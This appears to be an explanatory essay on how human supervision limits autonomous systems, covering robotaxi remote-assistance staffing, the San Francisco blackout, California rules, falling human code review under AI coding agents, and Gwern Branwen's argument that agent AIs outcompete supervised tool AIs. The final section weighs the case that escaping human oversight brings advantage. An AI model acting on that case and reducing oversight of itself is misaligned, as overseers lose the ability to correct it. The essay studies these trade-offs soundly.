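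Only Waymo disclosed its staffing numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. Many of these cars are parked or charging, however. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so if a working car averages 15 mph, about 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Agents answer requests from a common pool rather than watching particular cars. This shortens waits because a free agent can take the next request from any city they are trained for.

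None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles request help. Waymo says in its letter only that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves most of them before an agent answers. The staffing figures give a rough upper limit on how many requests agents can answer. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides 400,000 trips a week, so there are 1.8 minutes of staff time per trip, including idle time. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the agents could give up to five per trip. Human Progress takes the ratio of agents to cars as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting help. The ratio shows that people are involved for only a small part of the driving time, but it is compatible with several requests per trip or almost none.

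### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and staff could not quickly clear the spike in requests. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed, and Waymo paused the service.

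Such a queue can build quickly. If 1,000 cars each sent a 30-second question at once, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. In normal conditions the same agents might spend much of their time waiting for work. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Staff then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

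Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its letter to the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or offers fewer robotaxis. The last measure limits the service to what its supervisors can handle.

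California's regulators have begun to collect evidence on such failures. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it, how long it stood there, and whether several cars stopped at the same time. The department can respond by cutting a company's fleet or hours. Another rule, according to The Robot Report, requires a remote person to respond within 30 seconds when police or firefighters call. To meet such a limit, a company has to staff for its busiest moments.

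### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers face the same limit when agents write much of the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

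The researchers could not assign AI tools at random, so they compared each developer with colleagues in the same months. From this they attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI use, though other methods give smaller estimates. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may gain less.

Review grew far more slowly than the code:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
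| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Written comments give an estimate of how much careful reading the reviewers did. The number of pull requests that received one rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21/39), only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and reviewers approved most of the extra pull requests without comment. If the company had kept the share with comments at 39 per cent, the same amount of reading would have covered about 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times.

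It is unclear whether the company lost anything by this. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. If those measures are a fair guide, much of the earlier reading took up the supervisor's time and prevented little harm. But He and colleagues acknowledge that the measures miss defects that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain.

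Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, but less than 30 per cent of those from developers who ran fleets of agents. Part of this gap predates the agents, since only about 50 per cent of the same developers' pull requests were reviewed in early 2024. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8 per cent reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

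Automated reviewers don't seem to have removed the pressure of review volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that developers who use AI to review are free of this problem. Its interviews suggest that overload leads teams to adopt AI review, so the finding does not show that the tools fail. Many developers also check the AI's comments, which uses up some of the time saved.

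### Does review explain the missing releases?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. At those figures, each release has more than twice as much coding activity behind it as before.

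Review probably explains some of this. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests written with AI took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review than comparable ones written without it. But the company merged twice as many changes per developer, because it merged many of them with little or no human reading. If review were the main obstacle, teams that relaxed it should release much more, but nobody has yet compared releases under strict and relaxed review.

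Steps other than review can also delay a release. Somebody has to decide what to build, make the parts work together, and test and document the result. A team that releases once a month may put twice as many changes into each release without releasing more often. Review also cannot explain the flat downloads, since users don't download more software merely because developers have written more of it. The evidence is consistent with review being one of several limits, but its share is unknown.

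In other work, supervision makes the output usable. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026, that its systems could do research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. If those interventions were necessary, the company would have had fewer than half as many successes of that length without them. The figure comes from the company and leaves out how long each intervention took, which is needed to calculate the fan-out. If an agent needs ten minutes of help after each hour of working alone, one person can support seven agents. If it needs 15 minutes after every six hours, one person can support 25.

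### The argument from competition

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems under close human control will lose to systems that act alone. He was answering a proposal to make AI safe by letting it only inform or advise, while people approve and carry out every action. His argument has two parts:

1. A system that acts for itself is better at acting, because it does not have to wait for people. Whoever uses it therefore has an economic advantage over whoever keeps a person in between.
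2. It also becomes more capable, because it can choose which data to learn from, what to look up, which experiments to run and how long to think.

Branwen concludes that an agreement to build only advisers would be unstable, because the less restricted system is better on both counts, so each participant would gain by breaking the agreement.

The taxi companies' experience somewhat supports the first part. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars and have since loosened the rule. If an operator costs $30 an hour, that ratio costs $10 per car for each hour of driving, while one operator for 23 moving cars costs about $1.30. A company held to the old ratio would struggle to compete with one that was not. Waymo also relaxed its confirmation checks once they no longer suited the size of its fleet.

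But the advantage shrinks as the machines improve. At the same wage, Waymo's remote staff cost at most 88 cents a trip. A rival without them would save no more than that, and its cars would stay stuck whenever they needed advice.

Regulators can also change what competitors gain by taking risks. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. California withdrew the company's permit, Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding it. Nothing suggests that Cruise supervised its cars less closely than Waymo did, so the case shows only that one serious accident can cost a company more than it saves in wages over several years.

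Coding fits the argument better, because review takes up a large part of the time that agents save. The company in He and colleagues' study had a public target for merged changes, and people read a smaller share of changes carefully as output rose. Its measure of success included the extra changes but not the decline in careful reading. A competitor that kept reading 39 per cent of its changes carefully would have merged far fewer with the same staff. The competitor might not have lost customers, though, because much of the extra activity Demirer and colleagues measured never became a release.

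OpenAI's long tasks are evidence against the argument for now, because a rival that removed the people would have failed many of the tasks that succeeded with their help. That could change as agents need less help.

There is also some evidence against the second part. Motional, another of the companies that wrote to the senator, trains its system on path plans that its remote staff have reviewed, so that its cars need less help later. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote contacts in 2022, but only about 6 per cent by 2026. These are shares of all contacts, so they do not show how far the total fell, but they suggest that people's corrections can teach a system something it would have had trouble learning alone.

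Branwen's argument is strongest against supervision that takes a person's time for every action. A safety filter that corrects a steering command in milliseconds slows the car very little, and a rival that removed the filter would gain mainly by breaking the rule it enforces.
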